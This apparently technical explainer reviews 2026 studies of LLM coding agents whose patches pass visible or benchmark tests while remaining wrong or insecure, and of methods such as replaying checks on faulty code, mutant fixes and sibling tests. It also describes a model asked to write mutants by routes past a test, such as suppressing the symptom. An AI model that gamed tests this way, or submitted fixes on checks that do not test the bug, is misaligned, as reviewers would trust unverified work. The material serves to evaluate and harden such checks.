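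*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) made the comparison with current models on 112 bugs from 84 open-source projects in C, C++, Go and Rust. Each bug came with an exploit, the project's regression tests, and the tests the developers added with their fix. One bug made PHP's `range()` function crash on `range(9.9, [])`. The developers corrected the check that decides how to treat arguments of mixed types. A more defensive patch would raise an error whenever either argument isn't a string. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's existing tests, but the defensive one fails the developers' new test because it rejects `range(9.9, '0')`, which PHP is supposed to accept by converting the string to a number.

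With Claude Sonnet 4.0, 87 of the 112 fixes stopped the exploit, and 38 of those (44%) failed the developers' tests. With Sonnet 4.5, 41 of the 95 fixes that stopped the exploit failed those tests (43%), and with the newer Opus 4.7, 33 of 101 did (33%). The projects' existing regression tests caught few of these failures, since about 95% or more of each model's fixes passed them. Some of the failing fixes may be acceptable and differ only from a design choice in the developers' tests, so the true share of wrong fixes could be lower.

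The agents had not seen the exploit in those runs. Le and colleagues also ran Sonnet 4.0 on the 62 Go bugs with the exploit in its instructions, as a short readable program. The number of fixes that stopped the exploit rose from 43 to 59, but the number that passed the developers' tests rose only from 26 to 30. The share of exploit-stopping fixes that failed the developers' tests therefore rose from about 40% to about 49%.

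For the 25 C and C++ bugs, 23 fixes stopped the exploit and 9 passed the developers' tests, whether or not the exploit was supplied. The exploit for these bugs was usually a raw data file, which gives little indication of what the program should do with it, and the bug report already contained a trace of the crash.

A fix can also fail in the opposite way, by passing the program's ordinary tests but leaving the vulnerability in place. Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, looked for such cases in 1,030 runs of seven agent systems, all using the small model GPT-4o-mini. Some tasks asked for a repair to a real vulnerability and others for a secure version of an insecure snippet. In one task, the program built a shell command from outside input, so an attacker could insert their own commands. The agent added a length check and renamed some variables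 but kept the dangerous call. The tests passed because they used only harmless inputs.

Bai and colleagues confirmed 170 results of this kind, or 16.5% of the runs. In almost half of them, the agent had left out a security control altogether. They searched for suspicious code with an automatic scanner and a scoring rule rather than hidden tests. A researcher then read the flagged code, so the count misses any vulnerability that neither the scanner nor the rule flagged.

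### Why the rates cannot be pooled

These percentages look as if they measure the same thing, and averaging them would be tempting. They have different denominators:

| Study | The rate is a share of | A fix counts as wrong if it | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, three older tools | Patches by each tool, as Ye and colleagues report it | Is incorrect | 92–98% |
| Ahmed and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o | Fixes that passed another system's test | Fails developers' or regression tests | 21.8%, 33.0% |
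| The same, tests revealed | Fixes that passed the developers' tests | Breaks a regression test | 5.8%, 11.3% |
| Ceka and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o | All tasks with a patch | Passes the system's own test and fails hidden ones | 4–26% |
| Yang and colleagues, Qwen3.6-27B | Unfinished fixes, at the first pass in the right test file | Fails hidden tests | 28% |
| Le and colleagues, three Claude models | Fixes that stopped an exploit | Fails the developers' tests | 33–44% |
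| Bai and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | All valid runs | Passes functional checks and is insecure on review | 16.5% |

Anyone deciding whether to accept a fix that has passed its test needs to know what share of passing fixes are wrong. The figures from Ceka and Bai and their colleagues aren't calculated over passing fixes alone, so they can't be compared with the others, and they would be higher if they could be recalculated that way. The other studies also differ in what they count as a pass, from satisfying a generated test to surviving an exploit. Wu and colleagues decline to calculate a pooled rate across the studies they reviewed for this reason, and they warn that some audits inspect samples with a disproportionate number of suspicious patches.

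The way researchers run the grading can also change a rate by several points. Yang and colleagues first graded their agents' patches without the changes the agents had staged (marked for the next commit), which understated some models' success by up to 7 points. Le and colleagues found that an agent's edits to a test file could prevent the developers' tests from being added to it, so a correct fix counted as a failure. These collisions affected up to 32% of the cases in one complete run, and the researchers now restore those files before grading.

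The measured share of wrong patches also depends on how the patches are checked. Ye and colleagues collected 638 patches that 14 repair systems had produced for Java bugs. Researchers had read these patches and labeled 381 of them (60%) as wrong. Ye and colleagues then generated tests automatically from the developers' fixed programs, and those tests rejected 274 of the 381. The tests also exposed 10 wrong patches that researchers had labeled correct. Using the tests alone, roughly 45% of the patches would have counted as wrong.

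Three of the systems produced an identical patch for one bug in a charting library. One team of researchers called it correct, another called it overfitted, and a third couldn't tell. A panel of outside programmers also judged it overfitted. After Ye and colleagues discussed the patch with the other two teams by email, both agreed it was correct.

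## Checking how much the shown test rules out

Someone deciding whether to accept a single fix has the old code, the patch and the shown test, but usually no hidden test suite or panel of researchers to consult. They can still check how much the shown test rules out by running it on code that should fail.

1. Run the shown test on the faulty code, without the fix. It should fail.
2. If a reference fix exists, run the test on that. It should pass.
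3. Run the test on several *mutant fixes*, which are copies of a fix with a deliberate error in each. It should fail on them.

The first step takes a minute, so skipping it is hard to justify. The second step is often impossible because the project has no other fix, but someone porting a fix from another branch or grading an agent on a benchmark can do it.

### Running the test without the fix

Suppose the February fix is in `days.py`, the test is in `test_days.py`, and the agent has committed neither:

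```
git stash push days.py    # set the fix aside, keep the test
pytest test_days.py       # should fail
git stash pop             # bring the fix back
pytest test_days.py       # should pass
```

The test also has to fail on the old code because of the bug. If the agent put its leap-year rule in a new helper, `is_leap_year`, and its test imports that helper, the test will stop with an import error on the old code. This would happen whatever rule the helper contained, so the error doesn't show that the old code gets February wrong. The failure message should report 28 where the test expected 29.

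Xu and Wu automated the first two steps to find out how often agents' passing checks are relevant to the bug. For each check that an agent ran after its first edit, they separated the test files from the program changes, then reran the check on the faulty code, the agent's code at that point, and the reference fix. The agent was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Half of the 110 tasks came from SWE-bench Verified and half from SWE-rebench, a collection of issues filed after the model's training data ends.

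The agent ran 3,730 checks in 643 runs. Of these, 797 did not pass, 15 gave a different result when repeated, and 370 could not be compared, for instance because of import errors like the one above. The other 2,548 passed on the agent's code and divide like this:

| On the faulty code | On the reference fix | What the check is worth | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | It tests the bug | 1,007 (39.5%) |
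| Fails | Fails | It separates the bug from the agent's fix but rejects the developers' fix | 370 (14.5%) |
| Passes | Passes | It is a regression test | 1,141 (44.8%) |
| Passes | Fails | It is misleading, because it favors the faulty code over the developers' fix | 30 (1.2%) |

The checks in the last two rows make up 46.0% of the passing checks, and they would all have passed without any fix. This is a limited concern, because an agent should run regression tests, and many runs contained both regression tests and checks that failed on the faulty code. The greater concern is that in 23.8% of the runs without added feedback, the agent submitted a patch after seeing checks pass, but none of the comparable checks failed on the faulty code. A reviewer who replayed those checks on the faulty code would have seen this immediately.

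The second row is a reason to use the reference fix where there is one. Of the checks that failed on the faulty code, 26.9% also failed on the developers' fix. The developers' fix may sometimes be incomplete, but more often the check probably depends on a detail of the agent's own patch and so would be a poor test of any other patch.

Replay results also help somewhat in predicting which runs will pass the hidden tests. Xu and Wu scored their predictions on a scale where 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is a perfect ranking. Predictions based only on facts about the task scored 0.52, and adding the replay results raised the score to 0.69. The connection may not be causal, since a bug that is easy to test may also be easy to fix.

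### Telling the agent about the replay

An obvious next step is to give the agent the replay result and let it write a better test. Xu and Wu ran every task in three ways. In the first, the agent received no messages. In the second, it received a general reminder after each new passing check that such a check may cover only part of the issue. In the third, the experimenters immediately replayed each new passing check on the faulty code and told the agent the result.

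| | No message | Reminder | Replay result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that ended with passing checks but none that failed on the faulty code | 23.8% | 21.4% | 13.6% |
| Runs with at least one check that failed on the faulty code | 72.9% | 75.8% | 83.2% |
| Runs whose fix passed the hidden tests | 65.9% | 66.0% | 66.8% |

The replay result cut the share of runs in the first row by 7.8 percentage points compared with the reminder (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 12.9). Xu and Wu had decided beforehand that the smallest effect of practical interest was 10 points, which is above their estimate but within the interval.

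The fixes didn't get detectably better. The agent often seems to have kept much the same fix and found a better check for it. This helps a reviewer less than one might hope, because a wrong fix can also come with a check that fails on the old code and passes on the new.

The researchers repeated the experiment on 20 of the tasks with a second model, GPT-5.6 Terra. Without messages, 40.5% of Terra's runs ended with no passing check that tested the bug, compared with 18.9% of Sol's on the same tasks. The reminder alone lowered Terra's share by 7.5 points, and adding the replay result had no further detectable effect. When Sol had to submit a plan first and finish with a verification phase, its share was 8.3% without messages. Twenty tasks are too few to say which remedy is best. The reviewer can still do the replay without the agent's cooperation, and in the main experiment replaying on the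 faulty code took a median of 11 seconds per run.

### Running the test on wrong fixes

The faulty code is only one of many wrong versions of a program. The February 2024 test gets through the first two steps because it fails on the faulty code and passes on the full Gregorian rule (fix E), but it also passes on all four wrong fixes.

Programmers have long used *mutation testing* to judge test suites. They plant small errors in a program, such as a minus sign in place of a plus, and count how many the tests catch. The third step applies this idea to a fix. Fixes A to D can serve as mutants of fix E, and each one that passes shows something the test doesn't check. Fix C (29 days every fourth year) passes because the test contains no century year. Mutants may not resemble a particular agent's mistakes, but a test that accepts most of them probably stops few of that agent's wrong fixes.

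*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that includes test-writing tasks, replaces the code under test with a very crude mutant, a stub that does nothing, and requires the agent's tests to fail. Models pass this check about 10 to 15 percentage points more often than they satisfy an expert's checklist of what the tests should cover. A test that fails on the stub depends on the code, but it may still leave out most of the cases that matter.

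A surviving mutant doesn't always mean that the test is weak. Here is fix E with 400 changed to 16:

```python
year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 16 == 0)
```

It gives the right answer for every year despite looking like a mistake, because a number divisible by both 100 and 16 is also divisible by 400. A test that rejected this version would be wrong. Someone therefore has to compare each surviving mutant with the requirement before concluding that the test has a gap. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) automates part of this for short programming exercises that come with both a basic test suite and a much larger one. A mutant that passes the basic tests counts as evidence of a gap only if the larger suite catches it, and one that passes both remains undecided.

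Without a reference fix, a reviewer has to make the mutants from the agent's own fix, which may be wrong. If the agent submitted fix C, adding the missing century rule would produce a "mutant" that is more correct than the original. The reviewer therefore has to use the requirement to decide which versions the test should reject.

### Rigorous, lax and misaligned tests

*Beyond Fail-to-Pass* turns this idea into a way of classifying tests. Its example is the bug with the missing brackets in SymPy's printer, which the benchmark lists as sympy-21612. Three tests all fail on the faulty code but differ on the developers' fix and the wrong fix that simplifies the expression first:

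| What the test requires | Developers' fix | Simplifying fix | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| The printer's exact output for two expressions | Passes | Fails | Rigorous |
| Any output except the known wrong string | Passes | Passes | Lax |
| The simplified form, `c*(a**3+b)` | Fails | Passes | Misaligned |

A single wrong fix isn't enough to classify a test in general, so the study used 280 mutants of the reference fix for each issue. A language model, GPT-5-mini, wrote 56 of them by each of the study's four routes past a test, such as suppressing the symptom, and another 56 without special guidance. The researchers then ran every mutant against both the generated test and the developers' test:

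| | Mutant passes the developers' test | Mutant fails the developers' test |
|---|---|---|
| **Mutant passes the generated test** | Both tests accept it | Only the generated test accepts it |
| **Mutant fails the generated test** | Only the developers' test accepts it | Both tests reject it |

The *laxity rate* is the number of mutants in the top right cell divided by the number in all four cells. A test that is fail-to-pass with the reference fix is *rigorous* if its laxity rate is below 20.2% and *lax* otherwise. A *misaligned* test rejects the reference fix.

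The cutoff is the median of the fail-to-pass tests in the study, so half of them are lax by definition. A "rigorous" test can still let through nearly a fifth of the mutants even though the developers' test rejects them. The study treats the mutants in the bottom left cell as valid fixes that the generated test wrongly rejects, but some may be wrong fixes that the developers' test is too weak to catch.

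The mutants are also not a fair sample of wrong fixes, because the model that wrote them could read both tests. The main text describes mutants meant to pass both, but the prompt in the appendix asks for a patch that passes one and fails the other. The laxity rate therefore indicates how easily someone who has seen the test can write a wrong fix that passes it. An ordinary agent's wrong fixes might pass more or less often.

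The classes do predict whether a test helps with a repair. The researchers took tests that four separate tools had written, gave each one to a GPT-5-mini agent, and compared the agent's results with its results on the same issues without a test:

| Class | Tests | Correct without the test | Correct with it | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigorous | 552 | 67.3% | 75.8% | +8.5 |
| Lax | 552 | 69.5% | 69.5% | 0.0 |
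| Misaligned | 474 | 44.5% | 40.9% | −3.6 |

"Correct" here means that the fix passed the developers' tests. The lax tests all reproduced the reported bug, but on average the agent did no better with them than with the issue text alone. The issues in the first two rows were about equally hard for the agent without a test, so easier bugs don't seem to explain the advantage of the rigorous tests. That advantage also held when the researchers set the cutoff anywhere from 5% to 50%, and for each of the four tools separately.

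The loss from misaligned tests is less certain. The study's breakdown by tool averages to −5.5 points, not −3.6, and one of the four tools shows a small gain. The agent also made only one attempt per test. Still, a test that reproduces the bug may not help the agent, and one that expects the wrong outcome can make the fix worse.

### A loop that hardens its own test

CoHarden, the repair system that *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* proposes, builds mutants into the repair itself. It has no reference fix to work from, so it proceeds as follows:

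1. The agent writes a test that reproduces the bug, and may not edit the program yet. Its instructions favor results a user would see, such as printed output, over internal details.
2. The agent finds the cause, writes a fix and strengthens the test. It must confirm that the test fails without the fix and passes with it.
3. A language model writes up to 12 mutants of the current fix, three by each of the four routes.
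4. The system runs the mutants against the current test and the previous one. It counts those that the current test accepts and the previous one rejected.
5. If that count exceeds 20% of the mutants, the system restores the original test, keeps the fix and sends the agent back with examples. If the test has changed and the count is 20% or less, the loop ends. If the test hasn't changed, the agent gets the surviving mutants and tries again.

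The loop runs for at most five rounds. Writing the test first keeps the agent from fitting the test to a fix it has already written.

The stopping rule is weaker than "hardening" suggests. It compares each test only with the previous one, so a mutant that passes both doesn't count against the new test. The loop can therefore end with a test that accepts many wrong fixes, if the previous test accepted them too. Most issues leave the loop early, with only 106 of the 433 in the main experiment still generating mutants in the second round.

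CoHarden still resolved more issues than the systems it was compared with. Using GPT-5-mini, it resolved 69.4%, while the same agent writing a test and fix together without the loop resolved 61.4%. Two other systems that develop tests and fixes together, InfCode and Agent-CoEvo, resolved 61.5% and 58.2%, and SWE-agent, the best system that wrote only a fix, resolved 59.8%. With stronger models, CoHarden's lead over the best competing system was smaller, at 2.7 points with GPT-5.4 and 4.0 with Claude Opus 4.5.

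The researchers also removed parts of the system to see which mattered:

| Version | Issues resolved | Tests that were fail-to-pass with the reference fix |
|---|---|---|
| Full CoHarden | 69.4% | 78.9% |
| Without writing the test first | 62.4% | 70.2% |
| Without hardening | 61.0% | 82.6% |
| Without either | 61.4% | 72.7% |

Neither part achieved much alone. Writing the test first gave more fail-to-pass tests but no more correct fixes, as one would expect if many of those tests were lax. Hardening without an independent first test gained only one point, perhaps because the test and the fix already shared an error. Hardening also lowered the share of fail-to-pass tests, from 83.3% after the first step to 78.9% at the end. Some tests evidently became so strict, or so closely fitted to the agent's fix, that the developers' fix failed them.

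Extra effort explains part of the gain. An agent given the same five rounds but only general advice to review and improve its work resolved 63.8%. That leaves 5.6 points for the rest of CoHarden's design. Those points may not come from the mutants, because the feedback also tells the agent to look for related places in the code that need the same fix.

The full system cost $0.84 per issue, against $0.56 for the version without either part, and generating the mutants accounted for less than a tenth of the total. With Opus 4.5, the full system cost $18.07 per issue. A team could afford $0.84 for most bugs, but at $18.07 it might want to save the loop for important ones.

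### Finding the gaps in a benchmark's tests

*Are Benchmark Tests Strong Enough?* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies the mutant check to the developers' tests, which have served as the standard so far. Its system, STING, alters the functions that the reference fix changed and looks for mutants that pass the whole existing suite. After filtering out mutants that seemed to behave like the reference fix, STING found at least one such mutant in 385 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (77%).

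GPT-5-mini, which saw the issue and the tests, wrote surviving mutants for 380 tasks, while mechanical changes, such as replacing `==` with `!=`, produced them for only 50. In both groups, more than half of the survivors changed a condition or other logical expression, so a reviewer making mutants by hand could sensibly start with the conditions in the patch.

Li and colleagues examined 77 of the affected tasks to see what the tests had missed. In 56%, the tests tried too few inputs. In another 19%, they skipped a code path the fix had changed, and in 17% they ran the code but checked too little of the result. For example, one fix made Django's paginator return page objects instead of plain lists, but the test converted each page to a list before comparing it, so plain lists also passed. The remaining 8% depended on conditions the test didn't set up, such as an environment variable that already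 had a value.

STING then writes tests that reject the survivors. For example, Django's `escape()` function converts special characters into HTML codes, and its `urlize()` function reverses those codes before it creates links. The developers changed the codes and updated both functions, but an agent called Trae updated only `escape()`. Trae's patch passed because the developers' test checked only the output of `escape()`. A mutant with altered `urlize()` code also survived, so STING wrote a test that sends text through both functions and rejects Trae's patch.

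STING keeps a new test only if it passes on the reference fix and fails on at least one survivor. The test must also pass on rewrites of the reference fix that behave identically, such as ones with renamed variables or reordered statements. Checking against these rewrites and a final review by a language model removed 23% of the candidates, leaving 1,014 tests for 211 tasks. When Li and colleagues regraded the ten leading agents, the agents' scores fell by 4.2 to 9.0 percentage points.

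In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found a larger problem with the same benchmark. Their system first writes tests for fix-related lines that the current tests never run, then writes more tests to reject mutants that still pass. If a test rejects a mutant that at least two of three language models judge equivalent to the reference fix, the system loosens that test.

SWE-ABS strengthened the tests for 50.2% of the tasks. An earlier system, UTBoost, which wrote additional tests without making mutants, strengthened them for 2%. The new SWE-ABS tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests (19.8%), and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth. In one task, the developers' fix to Django's PostgreSQL client converted the password to text before passing it to another program. The original test used only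 a text password, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. They failed when SWE-ABS supplied passwords of other types, such as integers.

Four of the agents show how far the two systems differ:

| Agent | Original score | Drop with STING | Drop with SWE-ABS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trae with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 6.4 points | 16.6 points |
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 77.4% | 6.0 | 12.0 |
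| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 8.0 | 15.6 |
| EPAM with Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8% | 7.4 | 13.0 |

SWE-ABS covers 251 tasks and STING covers 211, but that difference is too small to explain why scores drop about twice as much under SWE-ABS. Its tests may catch more wrong patches or reject more correct ones, either of which would lower an agent's score. Yu, Cao and colleagues describe all the rejected patches as semantically incorrect, which assumes that the new tests are always right. Li and colleagues read 66 of the patches that STING's tests had rejected and judged them invalid, although they also mention one ambiguous case.

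## Choosing and writing a sibling test

Mutant fixes reveal what the shown test fails to check, and a sibling test can then check it. A sibling keeps the requirement of the shown test and changes the condition. Its expected outcome has to follow from the requirement, whatever the candidate fix happens to return. For the February function the requirement is the Gregorian calendar, so this is a sibling of the test for 2024:

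```python
def test_february_1900():
    assert days_in_month(1900, 2) == 28
```

### Siblings and new demands

A test that `days_in_month(2023, 13)` raises a `ValueError` is not a sibling, because it adds a new requirement. An error may be sensible there, but the original requirement doesn't cover month 13, so a fix can fail this test and still be correct.

The correct result for a sibling test can be unclear. February 1500 had 29 days in Europe, because the Gregorian calendar only began in 1582, but extending the Gregorian rule backwards gives it 28. Someone has to decide which answer the function should return before a test for 1500 can count against a fix.

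*TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in the coding benchmark DeepSWE that asked for CSV output to go to a file, so that `csv-stream:/tmp/out.csv` writes to `/tmp/out.csv`. The reference fix also handles a path that itself contains a colon, but many agents' patches don't. The task never made clear how to read such a path, so Yao and colleagues blame the task description and don't count the failure against the patches.

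They accept a new test as evidence against a patch only if it checks a requirement of the task, passes on the reference fix and fails on the patch. The first two conditions guard against different mistakes. A language model that writes tests from the description alone may get an expected outcome wrong, and running the test on the reference fix can reveal that. A test based on the reference fix alone may record a choice that the requirement leaves open. Yao and colleagues assume that three sets of behavior lie one inside the next:

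what the tests check ⊆ what the task requires ⊆ what the reference fix does.

A useful sibling test checks something that is in the second set but not the first. Tests that check anything else in the third set penalize a patch for not copying the reference fix. PatchDiff, an earlier tool, has this problem because it looks for any difference in behavior between a patch and the reference fix. Yao and colleagues report that reviewers could confirm a patch was wrong in only 28.6% of the cases they examined.

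A valid sibling test can fail on the reference fix if that fix is incomplete. For example, Django's fix for the quotation marks in JSON fields made Chinese text unreadable, so a valid sibling test that used Chinese text would have failed on it.

Copying the expected outcome from the candidate fix is worse. If the expected outcome for February 1900 came from fix C, the test would require 29 and reject the correct fix.

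The sibling also has to check enough of the result. If the shown test for `add_month` only checks that no exception occurs, a sibling that does the same for 31 March will still pass with the fix that catches the exception and returns the original date. In another DeepSWE task, one set of compressed data had to come out smaller than another. One agent's patch cut the data to one byte less than the limit, which left a corrupt file, but the official tests passed because they compared only the lengths. Comparing lengths on other data wouldn't have exposed the problem. Yao and colleagues propose a test that decompresses the result.

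### What to change

Suppose the shown test for `add_month` requires 31 January 2023 to give 28 February 2023. Here are four ways to change the condition:

| Change | Sibling | Wrong fix it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Another value on the same path | 31 January 2024 gives 29 February 2024 | One that always answers 28 February for 31 January |
| A boundary | 31 December 2023 gives 31 January 2024 | One that handles short months but not the end of the year |
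| A parallel code path | The same date, through an invoice printer that has its own date code | One that corrects only `add_month` |
| A case that must stay unchanged | 30 March 2023 gives 30 April 2023 | One that never returns a day after the 28th |

*Another value on the same path* is the easiest sibling test to write, and it catches fixes that depend on a particular feature of the shown input. *TensorBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents working on a numerical computing framework, includes a task that requires the code to always preserve its input's number type. One agent's patch of about 600 lines passed all 187 existing tests and 52 of the agent's own 53 new tests. The remaining test used 64-bit numbers, which the patch silently converted to 32-bit. A second patch failed two tests for the same reason.

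The new value may have to differ in a less obvious way. A DeepSWE task added assignment to parts of an array, including in reverse order, as in `a[::-1] = b`. The official tests always assigned from a separate array. One patch copied the elements one at a time, which works unless the source and target are the same array. If `a` is `[1, 2, 3]`, then `a[::-1] = a` should give `[3, 2, 1]`, but the patch overwrites the 3 before copying it and gives `[1, 2, 1]`.

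A test can also miss the fault even when it tries several values. The developers' test for django-12308, which Ahmed and colleagues reproduce, tries a nested dictionary, a list, a string, and a dictionary with a tuple as a key. The overfitted fix handles the first three correctly and shows the empty-field placeholder only for the fourth. The developers' test expects the fourth value to appear in Python's notation, a requirement that isn't in the ticket. A test that checked only that the placeholder was absent would have caught the same error without requiring a particular format.

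A *boundary* is a point where the required behavior changes, or where programmers often forget a case, such as zero or an empty list. *EXECCRITIC* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from django-14765, where the code had to reject a `real_apps` argument of the wrong type. The agent's first patch checked the type only `if real_apps`. Python treats an empty list as false, so an empty list got through even though it was the wrong type. A test with an empty list failed, and the agent changed the condition to `if real_apps is not None`.

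*A parallel code path* matters when two pieces of code must meet the same requirement. In the Django bug with the Chinese text, a sibling test that displayed the same text on a read-only page would have caught the agent's partial fix.

*A case that must stay unchanged* is a regression test chosen for this particular fix. The project's suite may already contain one, but a reviewer who has read the patch can test the inputs that the patch is most likely to break.

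### Four Februaries against five fixes

The February function is simple enough to compare siblings exactly. The correct number of days is in brackets:

| | 2028 (29) | 1900 (28) | 2000 (29) | 2023 (28) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original code, always 28 | Fails | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| A: 29 only in 2024 | Fails | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| B: 29 every year | Passes | Fails | Passes | Fails |
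| C: 29 every fourth year | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| D: every fourth year except all century years | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| E: the full rule | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The test for 2028, which many people would write first because it is the next leap year, catches only A. The test for 2023 catches only B. The test for 1900 catches B and C, and the test for 2000 catches A and D, so together they reject all four wrong fixes. No single year can do that, because A and D are wrong only in leap years, and B and C only in other years.

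A reviewer could choose 1900 and 2000 without having thought of any of these fixes. The exceptions in the calendar rule sort years into four groups: ordinary years, ordinary leap years, century years with a 28-day February, and century years with a 29-day February. The shown test covers ordinary leap years, and 2028 is another. Taking one year from each of the other groups gives 2023, 1900 and 2000. The same method works on most written requirements. A reviewer can look for words like "except" and "unless" and test a case on each side of the exception.

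As the first row shows, the test for 2000 fails on the original code, so it can reveal an incomplete fix. The test for 1900 passes on that code, so it can only reveal a regression. Many systems that generate tests keep only those that fail on the faulty code, so they would discard the 1900 test, although it is the only one of the four that catches fix C.

### Choosing at random

Someone who doesn't know where the boundaries are could pick conditions at random. If a fix is wrong in a fraction *q* of the conditions, each random sibling misses the fault with probability 1 − *q*, and the chance that *k* independent siblings all miss it is

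(1 − *q*)^*k*.

For a 95% chance of catching the fix, this has to be at most 0.05, which means

*k* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *q*),

or about 3/*q* when *q* is small. For years drawn at random from 2001 to 2400:

| Fix | Wrong years in 400 | Chance that 10 random years all miss it | Random years needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 303 | Below 0.001% | 3 |
| A | 96 | 6% | 11 |
| C | 3 | 93% | 398 |
| D | 1 | 98% | 1,197 |

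Random siblings quickly catch a fix that is wrong for many inputs. They are unlikely to catch fix C, though a single test of the year 1900 always does. Testing every year in the 400-year cycle once would take fewer tests than random choice for fix D. For fix C, it would take only two more and would be certain to catch the error. But few real functions have so few possible inputs.

Every random sibling also needs an expected outcome. Python's `calendar` module can supply 398 of them for the February function, but for a bug in a billing program, someone might have to work out each one by hand. Random testing therefore suits cases where a trusted implementation exists or where a property holds for every input. For example, `add_month` should never return a date in the same month as its input.

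Choosing a boundary case depends on the tester knowing the rule behind it. A tester who doesn't know that century years are leap years only when divisible by 400 won't think to test 1900, and if 1900 came up by chance, would wrongly expect February to have 29 days.

### Held-out siblings in benchmarks

MirrorCode, a benchmark from the research organization Epoch AI, pairs visible tests with held-out "dual" tests. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) similarly uses visible and hidden tests for each of its secure programming tasks. One solution, a function that checks whether a web address is safe, passed every visible test but failed the hidden ones for three kinds of address: those with several levels of subdomain, those with user details before the host name, and those with encoded punctuation. The second kind has long been used to disguise where a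 link goes. The address `https://bank.example@evil.example` looks like a bank's, but a browser treats `bank.example` as user details and goes to `evil.example`.

For the four methods the study could compare on all its benchmarks, between 5.6% and 18.8% of the solutions that passed the visible tests failed the hidden ones. Letting the model revise its code after a failed test can't help with these solutions, because they passed every visible test. In one setting, all 55 solutions passed the visible tests at the first attempt, so the model revised none of them, but five were wrong.

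A fix can also pass a sibling that its author never saw, as happened with a bug in Sphinx, a program that turns comments in code into documentation. The issue, sphinx-9230, concerned descriptions of parameters, such as

```
:param dict(str, str) name: blah blah
```

Here the parameter is `name` and its type is `dict(str, str)`. Sphinx split the text at the first space, which falls inside the type, and displayed `str) name (dict(str,)`. In Tao and colleagues' experiment, one agent wrote a test with this parenthesized type, and another wrote the fix. The second agent first changed an unrelated parser, and its fix failed the test. After two rounds of revision, it had found the right function and made it treat the last word as the name and everything before it as the type.

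The developers' test, which neither agent had seen, used a type in square brackets. The fix passed it and all 44 regression tests, because splitting at the last word works for either kind of bracket. A fix that searched for the closing parenthesis would have passed the first test but failed the developers' test. The final patch still contained the pointless change to the other parser, which tests of Sphinx's output were unlikely to reveal.

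A further sibling could test the patch's new condition, which accepts the last word as a name only if that word consists of letters, digits and underscores. Python programmers often document a parameter called `*args`, and its asterisk would fail the condition, so the code would take a different branch.

Yao and colleagues look for siblings like this automatically. One agent breaks the task description into small requirements and notes which ones the official tests cover. It reads the patch, looks for branches that no test runs, and writes tests for possible faults. A second agent rejects any test that checks something the description doesn't require.

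They applied this to 4,487 runs by recent models that had passed the official tests of five benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified. Of these, 1,545 (34.4%) failed the new tests, which lowers the overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%. Language models decided what each task required, so some of these failures may be unfair. The agent also wrote its tests after reading each patch, which makes them more likely to expose faults than a sibling test written in advance.

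Agents working on the same task often make the same mistake. A cheaper version of the system examined a random sample of runs and tried each new test on all the other runs of that task. On three of the benchmarks, it found 72.4% of the failures that the full version found, at 15.4% of the cost. A team that asks for several candidate fixes can likewise try any sibling test that catches one of them on the rest.

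### Deriving siblings from past fixes

Developers' fixes miss siblings too. In the database MariaDB, `NEXTVAL(x)` returns the next number from a stored counter called a sequence. If `x` wasn't a sequence, the server crashed. The developers added a check to the code for `NEXTVAL` and a regression test that called `NEXTVAL`. But `SETVAL(x, 1)`, which sets the counter, has separate code that lacked the check, so calling it still crashed the server.

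Rong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fix One, Miss Another*, describe a system called Reaper that found this crash by working from the earlier fix. It proceeds as follows:

1. Two language-model agents work out which part of the database query triggered the old bug. One reads the regression test and the other reads the patch. If they can't agree, the system discards that fix.
2. The system looks up that part in the database's grammar, the formal list of what a query may contain, and finds the alternatives in the same rule. `NEXTVAL` and `SETVAL` are two such alternatives.
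3. It puts an alternative into the old test and keeps as much of the rest as possible. A language model fills in anything missing, such as the second argument of `SETVAL`.
4. It runs the new query. Three more agents decide whether the result resembles the old failure, whether the requirement behind the old fix applies to the new query, and whether the result violates it.

The last step is needed because the old expected outcome usually doesn't fit the new query. In the database CockroachDB, an earlier fix made `make_date(0, 11, 11)` report an invalid year. Reaper derived a call to `make_timestamp` with month 13 of 2013, and the database returned 15 January 2014. An error about the year would make no sense for this call, but the underlying requirement that the database reject impossible dates applies to both functions. Month 13 was a new demand on the February function, but here it makes a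 sibling because the requirement to reject impossible dates already covers it.

Starting from nearly 4,500 past fixes in four databases, Reaper found 61 bugs that nobody had reported. The databases' developers confirmed 57 of them and have fixed 13. Most of the 61 caused wrong behavior without a crash, so only a test that specified the correct outcome could have revealed them. We can't infer from these figures how often a fix misses a sibling, because Reaper uses only alternatives in the grammar and discards fixes it can't interpret.

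In an eight-hour comparison on each database, Reaper found 38 bugs, and the best of three general-purpose testing tools found 7. When Rong and colleagues had Reaper replace a randomly chosen part of the old query, it found 1. Without the language model that fills in what is missing, it found 5, because many queries failed before they reached the code they were meant to test. A sibling test has to change the right part of the original test and keep the conditions that triggered the original bug.

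Rong and colleagues tested the judging step separately on 49 cases they had labeled themselves, 18 of which were real bugs. A language model that saw only the outputs wrongly reported 21 of the 31 harmless cases as bugs. With all three checks, the system wrongly reported 4 of the harmless cases and still recognized 16 of the 18 real bugs. The improvement came from telling the model what the old fix required, though the sample is small and the researchers selected it.

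### One test for each stated behavior

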